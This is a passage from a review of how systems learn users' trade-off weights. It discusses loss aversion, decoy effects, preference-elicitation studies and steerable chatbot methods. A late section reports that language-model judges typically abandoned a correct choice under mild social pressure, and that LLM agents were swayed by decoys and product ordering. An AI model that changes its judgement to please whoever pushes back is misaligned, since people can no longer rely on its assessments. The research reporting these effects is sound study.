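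The decoy results are harder to explain with fixed rankings, because nobody with a fixed ranking should prefer a decoy to the job that beats it. But these effects were small, and some workers may have confused the two jobs, since up to 12% of choices in some blocks went to the decoy. Experience did not change the effects consistently. In the group that began with choices only, the average reversal shrank from about 10 points to 2 in the first experiment and grew from about 4 to 6 in the second. In both experiments, the usual decoy effect appeared among the slower choices, which suggests that workers were comparing the jobs with one another.

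A third experiment, with 86 people in the analysis, used the same numbers for hypothetical choices about light bulbs, chocolate eggs, cars, gambles and neighbourhoods. The compromise effect was again reversed, and there was no decoy effect on average. Doing the jobs therefore did not cause the reversals.

These experiments are good evidence that experience can change a person's weights, but only weak evidence that context effects persist after experience. Forty short jobs is little practice, and the workers mostly learned about the jobs they already preferred. With more practice, including at jobs they had not chosen, they might still become as consistent as Plott expected.

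### Is loss aversion a mistake?

The four accounts imply different standards of error. If attention distorts steady weights, the distortion is a mistake. If people discover their preferences, their early choices are less reliable than their later ones. If people shift because they draw a sensible inference from the choice set, the shift is not a mistake. And if people construct their trade-offs on the spot, they may have no earlier preference to misreport.

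Loss aversion is harder to classify as an error, because people may really suffer from a loss. Loss aversion leads the chatbot user from earlier sections to keep the short reply they are used to, although the long one has the higher weighted sum. Someone who considers this a mistake would give the user the long reply, while someone who considers it a real concern for what the user gives up would leave them with the short one.

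Reck and Seibold (2021), in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, represent this disagreement with a parameter, π. They measure a person's welfare as ordinary utility plus π times the loss term, where π is 1 if loss aversion deserves respect and 0 if it is a bias. They then check which policies do well under both values.

Their example is retirement in Germany, where workers treat the official Normal Retirement Age as a reference point and see working beyond it as a loss of leisure. In their simulations, raising that age by a year improves welfare whether or not this feeling of loss counts. If it counts, workers benefit because fewer of their working years feel like a loss. If it doesn't, they benefit because they stop retiring earlier than is good for them. A large bonus for retiring late, however, can improve welfare if loss aversion is a bias but reduce it if loss aversion is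 a real preference. Policymakers can therefore evaluate some policies, but not all, without deciding whether loss aversion is a bias.

Tversky and Kahneman took up the same question at the end of their 1991 article. They argued that favouring the status quo is justified if people will feel the disadvantages of a change more keenly than its advantages. But the reference point that affects a choice may not affect how the person experiences the outcome. For example, a user may dread longer replies but stop noticing their length within a week. They also argued that when an agent decides on someone else's behalf, the agent's loss aversion shouldn't affect the decision, because the agent's own starting point doesn't affect how the other person experiences the result. They concluded that there is no general answer, and that each case depends on whether the person will feel the loss. Kahneman and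 Tversky (1984) had earlier distinguished an outcome's value in a decision from its value in experience.

This suggests asking how people fare once they have adapted. Their later choices can't answer that question, because people would choose whichever arrangement they were used to. The same user would refuse to give up long replies once they had adapted to them. A researcher would have to measure something other than choice, such as the user's satisfaction after a month with each arrangement.

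Many economists accept that step. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, observes that most proposals for judging welfare when people choose inconsistently equate welfare with well-being. Others doubt that anyone can measure well-being reliably enough to overrule people's choices.

### A range instead of a single weight

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, offer a way to judge options without deciding what people truly want. Under their criterion, option x is better than option y only if, in every admissible frame, the person never chooses y when x is available. A frame is a feature of the situation that can affect the choice but shouldn't affect how anyone evaluates the result, such as the order of the options or a number the person has just seen.

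Bernheim and Rangel suggest separating frames from features of the options by asking what would change if somebody else made the decision. A red car stays red whoever picks it, so its colour belongs to the option. A number that influenced the person's choice no longer does so when someone else chooses, so it belongs to the frame. A starting point can be either. If a company switches a user to long replies, the user still loses the brevity they were used to, and if that loss hurts, the hurt is part of the outcome. A starting point that exists only in the wording of a question is a frame.

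Suppose a person has equal base weights on warmth and brevity and a λ of 2, and that every starting point is an admissible frame. When choosing between a warmer reply and a briefer one, they act as if their weight on warmth were 1/3 if they are used to the briefer reply and 2/3 if they are used to the warmer one. Starting points between the two replies give weights between 1/3 and 2/3.

Bernheim and Rangel's criterion thus ranks one reply above another only if that reply scores higher at every weight on warmth from 1/3 to 2/3, and it does not pick out a single weight.

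| Warmer reply's advantage | Briefer reply's advantage | Choice at a weight of 1/3 on warmth | Choice at a weight of 2/3 on warmth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 1 point | Warmer | Warmer | Warmer reply is better |
| 4 points | 6 points | Briefer | Warmer | No ranking |
| 4 points | 9 points | Briefer | Briefer | Briefer reply is better |

The middle row is the choice between the long and short replies, so the criterion gives no answer in the case where people most need one. But it never counts a choice made in an admissible frame as a mistake, and its rankings never form a cycle. Bernheim and Rangel prove that any other criterion that never counts such choices as mistakes leaves at least as many pairs unranked.

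The size of the range depends on λ. With the average of 1.31 that Walasek and colleagues found for lotteries, the range runs only from 43% to 57%. The range also depends on which frames are admissible. Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to exclude frames that confuse or manipulate people, if the analyst justifies it. If a designer excludes every frame in which the person has something to lose, only the equal weights remain. Reck and Seibold in effect do this when they set π to 0, since they then rely on choices about gains and distrust choices about losses. Admitting more frames, such as decoys or different wordings, can only widen the range.

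### Values without a common measure

A range of weights can also arise without loss aversion. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option without regarding them as equally good. Philosophers call such options incommensurable. A weighted sum can't represent this, because it gives each option a number, so either one option scores higher or the two tie.

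Philosophers distinguish incommensurable options from equal ones by slightly improving one of them. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, applies this test to a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's who had to choose between joining the Free French and caring for his mother. If the two options were exactly equal, a slightly better chance of helping the war effort would settle the matter, but it seems clear that it would not. A minority of philosophers reply that one option is better and the student doesn't know which.

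This objection applies to pairs of options, not to the values themselves. Warmth and brevity may have no common measure, but almost everyone would accept one extra word for a much kinder reply. Wang uses a model by Hájek and Rabinowicz in which a person may reasonably weight their values in several ways. Two options are incommensurable if some of those weightings favour one and some favour the other. Wang suggests that an AI system could represent this with several reward models that have slightly different weights, and treat a choice as hard when the models rank the options differently.

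This is mathematically very close to Bernheim and Rangel's criterion. A person with equal base weights and a λ of 2 could look much like a person who finds every weight from 1/3 to 2/3 reasonable. For example, someone used to short replies might refuse a long one, and refuse it again after a small improvement, because of either loss aversion or a range of weights they find reasonable.

A loss-averse person and a person whose values have no common measure should behave differently when choosing between two replies that are both better on both attributes than the one they are used to. Loss aversion has no effect on this choice, so the loss-averse person has a single exchange rate, and if the replies tie, making one slightly warmer should decide it. The other person should remain undecided until the improvement is large. Loss aversion also predicts that people will lean towards whatever they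 started with, and that the lean will move when they get used to something else. Incommensurability predicts no particular lean, though undecided people may stay with what they have because they see no reason to change.

Wang argues that people can sometimes resolve a hard choice by thinking it over and forming a preference they did not have before, without learning any new facts. Loss aversion gives no reason to expect this unless the thinking changes the person's reference point.

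Both could occur in the same person, and Wang doubts that choices can reveal incommensurability. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may prefer Lisbon, may have picked at random between options they couldn't compare, or may have come to prefer it by deliberating. A survey could let people answer that they can't compare the two, but Wang expects that few respondents could distinguish this from being indifferent or unsure.

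## What goes wrong when a steerable model learns weights from its users?

A steerable model that assumes a user's weights are fixed and learns them from the user's answers will treat the effects of a default, a third option or particular wording as the user's own priorities. How this happens depends on how the system gets its weights, and several recent systems don't produce weights.

### Stating, comparing and fitting

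The simplest method is to let users enter the weights themselves. In *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023) observe that the problem would be easy if drivers could give weights such as 3 for scenery, 2 for traffic and 1 for road surface. They expect people to find such numbers hard to give, so they ask for comparisons instead.

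They assume that each user has a hidden list of weights and prefers whichever policy has the higher weighted sum, unless the gap is too small to notice. The method first finds the best policy for each objective and has the user compare these policies to choose a benchmark. It then uses further comparisons to estimate the ratio of some other policies' value to the benchmark's value for that user. Each ratio gives an equation, and solving the equations gives the weights. With two objectives, one ratio is enough. For example, a user who values the long reply (8 for warmth, 3 for brevity) exactly as much as the short one (4 and 9) must give warmth a weight of 0.6.

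Real users are less consistent than this, and most systems that learn from comparisons allow for it with the Bradley–Terry model, a logistic formula from 1952. If reply A scores a₁ for warmth and a₂ for brevity, reply B scores b₁ and b₂, and w is the user's weight on warmth, the formula is:

P(user picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−kD)), where D = w(a₁ − b₁) + (1 − w)(a₂ − b₂)

D is A's weighted sum minus B's, and k measures how consistently the user picks the reply with the higher sum. If the sums are equal, D is zero and the user is equally likely to pick either reply. When A is the long reply and B is the short one, D is 10w − 6. If k is 1, a user whose weight on warmth is 0.7 picks the long reply 73% of the time, and a user whose weight is 0.5 picks it 27% of the time.

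The system fits the model by searching for the values of w and k that make the user's actual choices most probable. It needs choices from several different pairs of replies, because a single pair can fit more than one combination of w and k. For example, if a user picks the long reply over the short one 73% of the time, w could be 0.7 with a k of 1, or 0.65 with a k of 2.

The formula treats inconsistency as random noise, which averages out over many choices. Loss aversion doesn't average out, because it biases users toward the familiar reply every time.

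The standard formula also doesn't account for users who can't decide. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, note that researchers commonly discard such answers, even though these answers show where the objectives conflict. Discarding them makes the weights w harder to estimate, because an undecided user is often close to a tie, and near-ties are what narrow down w.

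### Surveys and past conversations

Other systems don't ask about replies. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) starts from survey answers. One network summarises a person's answers as 32 numbers, and further networks use those numbers to steer a language model. When the model picks an answer from a list, one of these networks produces a vector that the system adds to the model's internal activations. When the model writes free text, another produces 16 artificial tokens that the system inserts at the start of the input. The system also chooses which survey questions to ask. With American and British answers to the World Values Survey, asking 6% of the questions kept 94% of the improvement from a full set of answers.

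The 32 numbers aren't weights on named objectives, and such weights would be hard to get from this kind of survey. A person's response to an item such as "religion is important in my life" doesn't show what they would give up for religion. Someone could also agree that warmth and brevity both matter without revealing how much of one they would give up for more of the other.

Xu and colleagues assume that people's priorities hold across situations. Their profiles helped predict answers that the system had not seen, but those answers came from the same survey. This shows that a person's answers within one survey are consistent with each other, but it doesn't show whether the same person would set the same priorities in another situation.

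*UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) uses past conversations in which a user read a first reply and asked for changes. It compares the model's internal activations for the first reply with those for a revised one, averages the differences over many conversations, and adds the result to the activations when the model answers a new question.

This vector describes a change from the model's usual reply, so it depends on what that reply is. Suppose a user wants a brevity of 6 and the model's first replies score 3. The user keeps asking for shorter replies, and the vector comes to add about three points. If the company then changes its standard instructions so that first replies already score 6, the same vector would raise them to 9. Wang and colleagues warn that a vector may need re-estimating after a model update, but a change of instructions could cause the same problem without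 any change to the model.

Sliders can also act on a model's activations. In *Steerable Chatbots* and *DimSteer*, two 2026 systems discussed below, a slider sets how strongly the model leans towards a quality such as luxury or formality. The table compares what these methods store.

| What the user does | System | What the system stores | Weights on named objectives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares policies | Shao and colleagues | One number per objective | Yes |
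| Answers a survey | Xu and colleagues | A profile of 32 numbers | No |
| Asks for revisions | Wang and colleagues | An average change in activations | No |
| Moves a slider | Steerable Chatbots, DimSteer | The strength of a push in one direction | No |

One mixed case is LoRe, a 2025 method that Xu and colleagues use for comparison. It gives each user a set of weights, but the weights apply to reward components that all users share, not to objectives such as warmth.

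A system that stores no trade-off weights can still make errors when trade-offs shift. Those errors are harder to see, because nobody can read an exchange rate from the system's activations.

### One user, two defaults

Suppose a user gives warmth and brevity equal weights of 0.5 and has a λ of 2, so that losses count double. The chatbot's default replies score 7 for warmth and 3 for brevity. It offers a new style that scores 5 for warmth and 6 for brevity. The switch would gain three points of brevity, worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and lose two points of warmth, worth 2 × 0.5 × 2 = 2. The user rejects the new style because the loss outweighs the gain.

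A system that assumes a linear weighted sum concludes that the default must have the higher total:

7w + 3(1 − w) > 5w + 6(1 − w), so w > 0.6

Now suppose that the same user has a default of 3 for warmth and 7 for brevity, and the chatbot offers a style that scores 6 and 5. The user would gain three points of warmth, worth 1.5, and lose two points of brevity, worth 2, so they reject this offer too. The system now concludes:

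3w + 7(1 − w) > 6w + 5(1 − w), so w < 0.4

A fixed weight cannot be both above 0.6 and below 0.4, but a system that only observes the user's choices under one default will never encounter the contradiction.

More data from that default will not reveal the mistake. Suppose the user starts from warm replies and considers many offers to trade some warmth for brevity. An offer that takes away a points of warmth and adds b points of brevity is worth 0.5b − a to the user. If the user's choices are noisy in the way the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the probability of accepting depends on k(0.5b − a). A linear model with a weight on warmth of 2/3 and a consistency of 1.5k gives exactly the same probability, because 1.5k × (b/3 − 2a/3) = k(0.5b − a).

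The wrong model therefore fits perfectly. It would predict new choices from the same default as well as the true model does, so the usual test on held-out choices would not reveal the error. More choices only shrink the margin of error around the wrong estimate. If the margin is 0.10 after 50 choices, it will be about 0.05 after 200, and the system's range for the weight on warmth will narrow from 0.57–0.77 to 0.62–0.72. The user's underlying weight of 0.5 lies outside both ranges.

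Pooling data from the two defaults doesn't solve this either. With equal numbers of mirror-image offers, the estimate would be 0.5, which happens to match the user's underlying weight. But with that weight, each of the two offers above totals 5.5 against 5 for the default, so the system would predict that the user accepts both, when the user actually rejects both.

Even if the system avoids defaults by showing two new replies and asking the user to pick one, the user can still compare both with what they are used to, as in the two-jobs problem. If one reply scores 6 for warmth and 5 for brevity, and another scores 5 and 6, they tie under equal weights. Someone used to the warm default of (7, 3) sees the first as a loss of one point of warmth for a gain of two points of brevity, which breaks even, and the second as a loss of two for a gain of three, which is worth −0.5. They pick the warmer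 reply. Someone used to the brief default of (3, 7) picks the briefer one, by the same arithmetic.

Such an error could also sustain itself. A system that settles on a weight of 2/3 will write warmer replies. If the user gets used to them, later choices will also start from a warm default and will seem to confirm the estimate.

This depends on the user being loss averse about warmth and brevity. Many people aren't loss averse, at least in gambles, and a user who weighs gains and losses equally (λ = 1) would give the same answers from both defaults.

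### A driving style that no weights selected

Researchers have tested parts of this problem with people, including whether a weighted sum of criteria can identify the option they like best. For *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (2021), Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues built five driving policies for a simulated car. In the first phase, 50 people compared every pair of policies on five criteria, including speed, predictability and collision risk, and said which policy they would rather ride with. They also rated the importance of each criterion.

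The researchers then combined the criteria using nine weight vectors. One was the average of the participants' importance ratings, which were nearly equal, from 0.18 to 0.22. Another came from a regression of overall preferences on the criteria. Policy C ranked first under all nine vectors and was also the overall favourite.

The alternative was to look for a policy with acceptable scores on several criteria rather than the one with the highest weighted sum. This produced mixed policies, which switched at random among the five original policies as the car drove. One mix used Policy E 65% of the time and Policy C 31%. In a second phase with 41 people, 66% preferred this mix to Policy C.

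This result is hard to explain with a linear rule. If riders valued a mix at the average value of its parts, almost anyone who preferred this mix to Policy C would also prefer Policy E to Policy C. But Policy C had beaten Policy E in the first phase.

The evidence is modest, though. There were two mixes, and 71% of people preferred Policy C to the other one. The winning mix passed a one-sided test with a p-value of 0.03, but correcting for two attempts would raise that to 0.06. The result is also about curvature, not shifting preferences. Because Bhatia and colleagues compared majorities, their study doesn't show what any one rider's weights were.

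### Making the answers fit the model

A fitted model also assumes something about how people turn their values into choices. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested whether researchers could change this step without changing people's values. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the common practice of training models on people's comparisons.

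Their participants learned a delivery game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 points for reaching its goal. They then compared pairs of short paths. One way to compare two paths is to add up the points each one earns. Another is to measure how many points the decisions in each path lose relative to the best possible play. The two methods can rank the paths differently, as when one path picks up coins but ends far from the goal.

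The researchers tried to move people towards each rule and compared them with control groups.

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Towards adding up points | Towards judging decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the relevant figure for each path | 39 to 43 | Significant shift | Significant shift |
| Taught the rule beforehand | 10 | Significant shift | Significant shift |
| Taught the rule in one game, then tested another | 10 | Significant shift | No clear shift |
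| Changed only the wording of the question | 9 | Small, significant shift | Small shift, not significant |

In the wording experiment, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the others answered either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In a further version, with tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place, neither new wording significantly shifted people towards its intended rule, and one instead significantly shifted them towards judging decisions.

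So an interface can change people's choices even when everyone has learned the same values. Teaching had a strong effect, while wording alone had little. A company that trains its annotators to answer as its model assumes will get data that fit the model well, but that fit is weak evidence that people would have chosen the same way without the training. A better fit also doesn't guarantee better results. People who had learned to add up points made choices that matched that rule more closely, but the system learned comparatively poor rewards from those choices.

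These experiments didn't measure anyone's own weights. The researchers told people what each event was worth and put different people in each group. They also left out every pair for which someone answered "can't tell".

### When somebody swaps the answer

An experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) suggests that users may not catch a system's mistakes even if it shows them what it has recorded. Wu asked 50 online workers to each compare 20 pairs of chatbot replies. After some of the choices, a new page showed the chosen reply and asked the worker to justify the choice. For four pairs per worker, the page instead showed the rejected reply, under a heading that labeled it as the worker's choice.

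The workers did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 workers missed all four of theirs. In 21% of cases, they justified the choice with content that appeared only in the reply they had rejected. One worker picked an answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the swapped answer for its accuracy, although it wrongly described Lucifer as a planet.

In another 34.5% of cases, the justification matched the reply they had chosen. These people may have remembered their choice and not noticed, or not mentioned, that the page showed a different one. The page showed only one reply, which made a swap harder to spot. Many of the choices may also have been close, since the workers agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time.

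The swaps came after the choices, so they don't show that context changed anyone's preference. Wu didn't measure weights, and he leaves to future research whether people would make the same choice twice. But his experiment does cast doubt on a common safeguard. If a chatbot tells users "you seem to prefer warmer replies" and they agree, their agreement may be weak evidence of what they prefer.

He also trained reward models on a standard dataset with some of its labels reversed, to see how much damage wrong labels do. With 10% of labels reversed at random, the smaller model's accuracy in picking the preferred reply fell by only 0.9 percentage points, and with 30% it fell by 4.5. The gap between its scores for preferred and rejected replies shrank much faster, halving when about 16% of labels were reversed. For a larger model, the gap halved at about 33%. A developer who checks only accuracy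 could therefore easily miss the damage.

Wu nearly destroyed the signal by reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the weakest preferences, but reversing the 30% with the clearest preferences left it largely intact. Decoys and defaults mostly change close choices, so the errors they cause would be the more damaging kind. However, Wu reversed every label in the group, whereas a decoy would change only some of them, and he studied reward models trained on many people's choices, not models that learn one user's weights.

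### Sliders and calibration

In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2026) had fourteen people use four chatbots, each with a different way of setting a single preference. The tasks included buying gifts, where the preference ran from budget to luxury, and planning a holiday, where it ran from touristy to hipster. With the first chatbot, people could only type requests. The second had a slider from −100 to 100, the third learned a setting from comparisons before the conversation began, and the fourth adjusted its setting based on what the user said.

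People first rated their preference on each dimension from 1 to 10. The table shows the correlation between those ratings and the replies, where 1 is perfect.

| How the chatbot got its setting | Correlation between the user's rating and the replies |
|---|---|
| Comparisons before the conversation | 0.59 |
| Slider | 0.46 |
| Learning during the conversation | 0.26 |
| Typed requests only | 0.11 |

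The comparisons' apparent advantage is misleading, because that chatbot's learned setting had almost no correlation with its replies (0.04). People may have got what they wanted mainly by typing corrections. One participant's setting ended up at −75, strongly towards budget, but they then kept asking for things like designer options.

The chatbot showed two replies with different settings, moved the less preferred setting halfway towards the other, and repeated this two or three times. If the settings start at −100 and 100, two mild preferences for the lower one produce a final average of −75. If a default or the order of the replies influences the first answer, there are hardly any later answers to correct it.

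Bo and colleagues adjusted one dimension at a time, so nobody had to give up one good to get another, and the settings don't imply an exchange rate between goods. The study had 14 participants, so the differences between the methods are uncertain. Six participants were most likely to reuse the slider, five the chatbot that learned as they talked, and three the one that used comparisons.

In *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026), the system determined what the sliders controlled. For each writing task, it generated 30 drafts, found the main ways they differed and offered up to three sliders with labels such as Formality, Urgency or Vividness. The middle of each slider represented the original draft. Sixteen people did five tasks with the sliders and the same five by typing instructions.

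All 16 participants agreed that the sliders covered things they wanted to adjust, but 15 said they would not have thought to ask for the same changes. One person had wanted a storm to feel more uncomfortable but could not find words for it until a slider labelled Dissonance appeared. The sliders also cut the average time per task from 5.7 minutes to 3.2. But participants split evenly on which interface they would use for their own writing.

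This fits the idea that people construct preferences from what the situation supplies, but also the idea that they already had the preferences and only lacked the words. A small follow-up suggests caution about either reading. Eight other people judged lists of possible slider labels for the same tasks, and they rated 81% of the labels from DimSteer useful, compared with 84% of labels that a language model had made up for the task. If people approve of most plausible sliders, their approval reveals little about what they wanted beforehand.

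Like ChatGPT's menus, these sliders don't set weights. Their positions also don't cleanly measure what users want, because participants were lukewarm about whether each slider changed only what its label described. Zero is the original draft, so two users who want the same result could leave the slider in opposite positions if one starts from a formal draft and the other from a casual one. Mallavarapu and Gu did not vary the draft to test whether people would end up with the same text.

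None of these studies measured one user's weights under two defaults or with two sets of replies. The two-default example is therefore a prediction about chatbot users, based on experiments with mugs, jobs and other goods. The studies don't show whether the shift happens with warmth and brevity, or how large it would be.

### Language models as stand-ins for users

Developers often test personalisation on simulated users, because testing on real people is slow and expensive. Wang and colleagues built 40 simulated users from public LinkedIn profiles. A language model played each user in 60 conversations, and another language model, given the same profile, judged the replies. The best version of UPSHIFT raised the smaller chatbot's rating, on a scale like the one used in chess, from 1364 to 1605. A user's own vector also worked better than other users' vectors. But the test didn't vary what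 a simulated user was accustomed to, so it can't show whether the vectors would still work under a new default.

Language models have context effects of their own. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as recruiters for six jobs. In their nursing example, the first candidate had three years' experience of clinical decision-making and six of patient care, and the second had six and three. The researchers told the models that the two skills were equally important, so the two candidates tie on a weighted sum. A third candidate, with two and five years, was worse than the first on both skills.

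Adding such a decoy raised the probability of choosing its target for all six jobs with GPT-3.5 and for five of the six with GPT-4. This violates regularity, as the classic decoy effect does. The researchers averaged over every order of the candidates, so position doesn't explain the effect, and a warning about decoys did not remove it. GPT-4 also showed signs of a compromise effect.

Both models are now old, and the experiment had them judge candidates for an employer, not imitate a particular person. More recent evidence concerns other influences on choice. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 17 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, choose between pairs of products on a shopping website, and 30 people made the same kind of choice. Seeing a product first changed people's choices by 4 percentage points, a higher rating by 5, a lower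 price by 9.4 and a sales message such as "best seller" by 9.9. The largest effect on a model's choices was more than 90 points.

A shopper with no other instructions can reasonably respond strongly to price or ratings, but not to the order in which products appear. The main experiments offered only two products at a time, so they couldn't reveal decoy effects, and they tested models as shopping agents rather than as simulated users. The experiments still show that a model's sensitivity to context can be very different from a person's. A developer who tuned a system on simulated users might correct for shifts that real users don't have, or correct by the wrong amount.

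Social pressure is a further problem for simulated conversations. Wu also tested language models as judges of chatbot replies. When he calmly told them they had chosen the reply they had rejected, nine of the 15 models almost always detected the mistake. But when he correctly named their choice, said he thought the other reply was much better and asked them to reconsider, the typical model switched 91% of the time. A simulated user that switches this easily might soon agree with whatever style the chatbot recommends.

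Researchers can avoid these quirks by writing the user's preferences as a formula. One of Xu and colleagues' datasets contains simulated diners, each with a fixed taste for spicy and vegetarian food and some random noise in their choices. Because of this noise, even a method given each diner's true taste would predict only 66% of the choices. But the diners' tastes never change with the menu or with what they ate last week. A method that assumes fixed preferences might fail on people because their preferences do shift in these ways, but it can't fail on these diners for that reason.

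## How could a system learn trade-offs that do not hold still?

One list of weights is enough for a simulated diner whose tastes never change. For a person whose answers shift, the system could ask questions that avoid the shift, estimate the shift along with the weights, or let the weights vary with the situation. It could also keep a range of weights, or have users judge finished replies instead of asking them about weights.

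### Questions with a common baseline

Loss aversion doesn't affect a choice between two options that are both at least as good as the starting point on every attribute. A chatbot could therefore show a reply that is neither warm nor brief, then ask which of two better replies the user would like instead.

The user in the two-defaults example weighted warmth and brevity equally and had a λ of 2, but their answers implied a weight on warmth above 0.6 when they started from one default and below 0.4 when they started from the other. Suppose the same user starts from a reply that scores 3 for both warmth and brevity, and chooses between the same pairs of replies.

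| Choice (warmth, brevity) | Value of the first reply's gains | Value of the second reply's gains | User picks | Implied weight on warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 6) or (7, 3) | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5 | 0.5 × 4 = 2.0 | (5, 6) | Below 0.6 |
| (6, 5) or (3, 7) | 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5 | 0.5 × 4 = 2.0 | (6, 5) | Above 0.4 |

The two answers now agree with each other and with the true weight of 0.5. Further pairs would narrow the range.

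Showing someone a plain reply, however, doesn't make it their reference point. In the two-jobs problem, people compared both new jobs with the one they were leaving. A user who has read warm replies for a year may see (5, 6) as a loss of warmth, whatever the chatbot shows first. The designer can check for this by repeating the questions after the user has used a different default for a while. If the plain reply works as a baseline, the answers should stay the same.

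The questions also have to show users the range of each attribute, as swing weighting does.

### Letting biases cancel out

Decision analysts have looked for sequences of questions in which the errors offset one another. In *A Systemic Perspective on Bias Mitigation in Decision Analysis*, Lahtinen, Hämäläinen and Jenytin studied Even Swaps, a method for choosing among options such as offices. The person changes one attribute of an office, for example by giving it the same commute as another office, and names a change in a second attribute that would exactly compensate. Once all the offices have the same commute, the person can ignore it and move on to the next attribute.

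Each swap is a matching question, so loss aversion can distort it. People also tend to give extra weight to the attribute they use to state the compensation. If one of the real options serves as the reference point throughout, these errors can build up in favour of a single option.

Lahtinen and colleagues propose using an invented reference option instead. For apartments renting for €700, €800 and €900 a month, the reference option might cost €800 and be average in size and condition. They also suggest changing the reference point repeatedly, and stating every compensation in an attribute that is the same for all the options. Another technique is to drop the weakest options partway through and start again, which narrows the ranges people have to think about.

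They tested combinations of these techniques on simulated decision makers with known weights and biases. The original procedure gave the same result as a bias-free one in 86% of cases, and the improved versions did so in 92% to 98%. The best version needed about twice as many swaps as the others, which is a lot of work for someone setting up a chatbot.

*On preference elicitation processes which mitigate the accumulation of biases* (2020) adds that its techniques can also be used in swing weighting and trade-off questions, without numerical adjustment of the answers. A designer therefore doesn't have to guess a user's loss-aversion coefficient, λ. But the paper's simulations assumed that a bias-free answer exists, and they raised the weight of a lost attribute by at most 40%, while many estimates of λ imply a larger increase.

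### Estimating weights and loss aversion together

Another approach is to accept biased answers and estimate the bias. Suppose a user has a warm default, and the system offers only trades that give up warmth for brevity. With enough choices, the system can work out how much brevity the user wants for each point of warmth lost. If w is the weight on warmth, that rate is λw/(1 − w). All four users in the table have a rate of 2.

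| Weight on warmth | λ | Brevity wanted per point of warmth lost, from a warm default | Warmth wanted per point of brevity lost, from a brief default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 3 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.80 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.125 |

The system can't distinguish these users by offering trades only from the warm default, however many it offers. From a brief default, the rate is λ(1 − w)/w, which differs for each user. Multiplying the two rates gives λ², and dividing the warm-default rate by the brief-default rate gives the square of w/(1 − w). If both rates are 2, λ is 2 and the weights are equal.

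The system could estimate the second rate without changing the default, by offering even warmer and longer replies. But a fixed, context-free preference could produce the same answers if the user thinks a warmth of 7 is enough and a brevity of 3 is the least they will tolerate. The system must change the default to find out whether the point where the user's trade-off rate changes moves with it.

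Two defaults are not always enough either. In Tversky and Kahneman's model, as presented in *Choice with Endogenous Categorization* (2020), each attribute has its own λ, so two rates of 2 also fit a user with a weight of 0.67 on warmth, a λ of 1 for warmth and a λ of 4 for brevity. Questions with a common baseline would identify the weights whatever the λs are.

A system can't estimate λ from those questions, however. *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026), a study of gambling choices, estimates each participant's λ and selects one of six rules for setting their reference point. Under the rule that sets the reference point at zero, none of the outcomes are losses, so λ has no effect on the fit. A system therefore needs some questions with only gains and some with losses.

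A chatbot could use a similar list of rules for setting the reference point, such as using the current default or the average of last month's replies. The designer should set the list in advance, because Blow and Crawford's results show that a theory with a free reference point can explain almost anything.

In *The trade-off between money and travel time*, De Borger and Fosgerau estimate their model from a large survey and show that it can recover a "reference-free" value of time from choices between money and travel time. The result depends on the model being right, since nobody can observe a reference-free choice to check it against.

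A person's preferences are easier to recover if the reference point affects only what they notice. In *Reference Dependence and Random Attention* (Kovach and Suleymanov, 2021), the reference point directs attention, and preferences can be uniquely identified no matter how attention depends on the reference point and the options. This assumption may fit a user who never opens the settings menu, but it is less plausible for someone who has just read two replies side by side.

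### Prospect theory as a training method

Some methods for training language models also have a reference point and a λ, but they address a different problem. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) train a model on replies that people have marked as desirable or undesirable, using a formula based on prospect theory's value function. A reply counts as a gain if training has made it more likely by more than a reference amount, which measures how far the whole model has moved from its original version.

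The two λs in the formula set how much desirable and undesirable examples count. Both are 1 by default, which means no loss aversion. When one kind of example is more common, Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend values that give the desirable examples 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of the undesirable ones. They chose this range because it worked well in their experiments, not because it describes anyone's preferences.

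On one maths test, a model trained with KTO scored 13.5 points higher than the same model trained with direct preference optimization, a standard method that learns from pairs of replies. But KTO treats each reply as good or bad overall, so it can't represent how much brevity a user would give up for warmth.

The same is true of later methods that build on the idea. *MR-Align* (2025) adapts KTO to make reasoning models more factual. *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) uses a reference value that the model learns during training. This helps with unpaired and inconsistent labels, but the value is not an estimate of what a particular user is used to.

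### Letting options affect each other

A choice model can also include the effects of the other options. *DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds each option's utility from the option's own value, terms for how each other option changes that value, and further terms for the effects of pairs and larger groups. A decoy effect is then a positive term from one other option, and a compromise effect is a positive term from a pair of extreme options.

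A neural network estimates these terms from the features of the options, and the designer sets the maximum group size. Zhang and colleagues compared DeepHalo with other models on data about trips in London and hotel bookings on Expedia. The table shows the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each model gave to the option people chose, calculated from the models' test scores.

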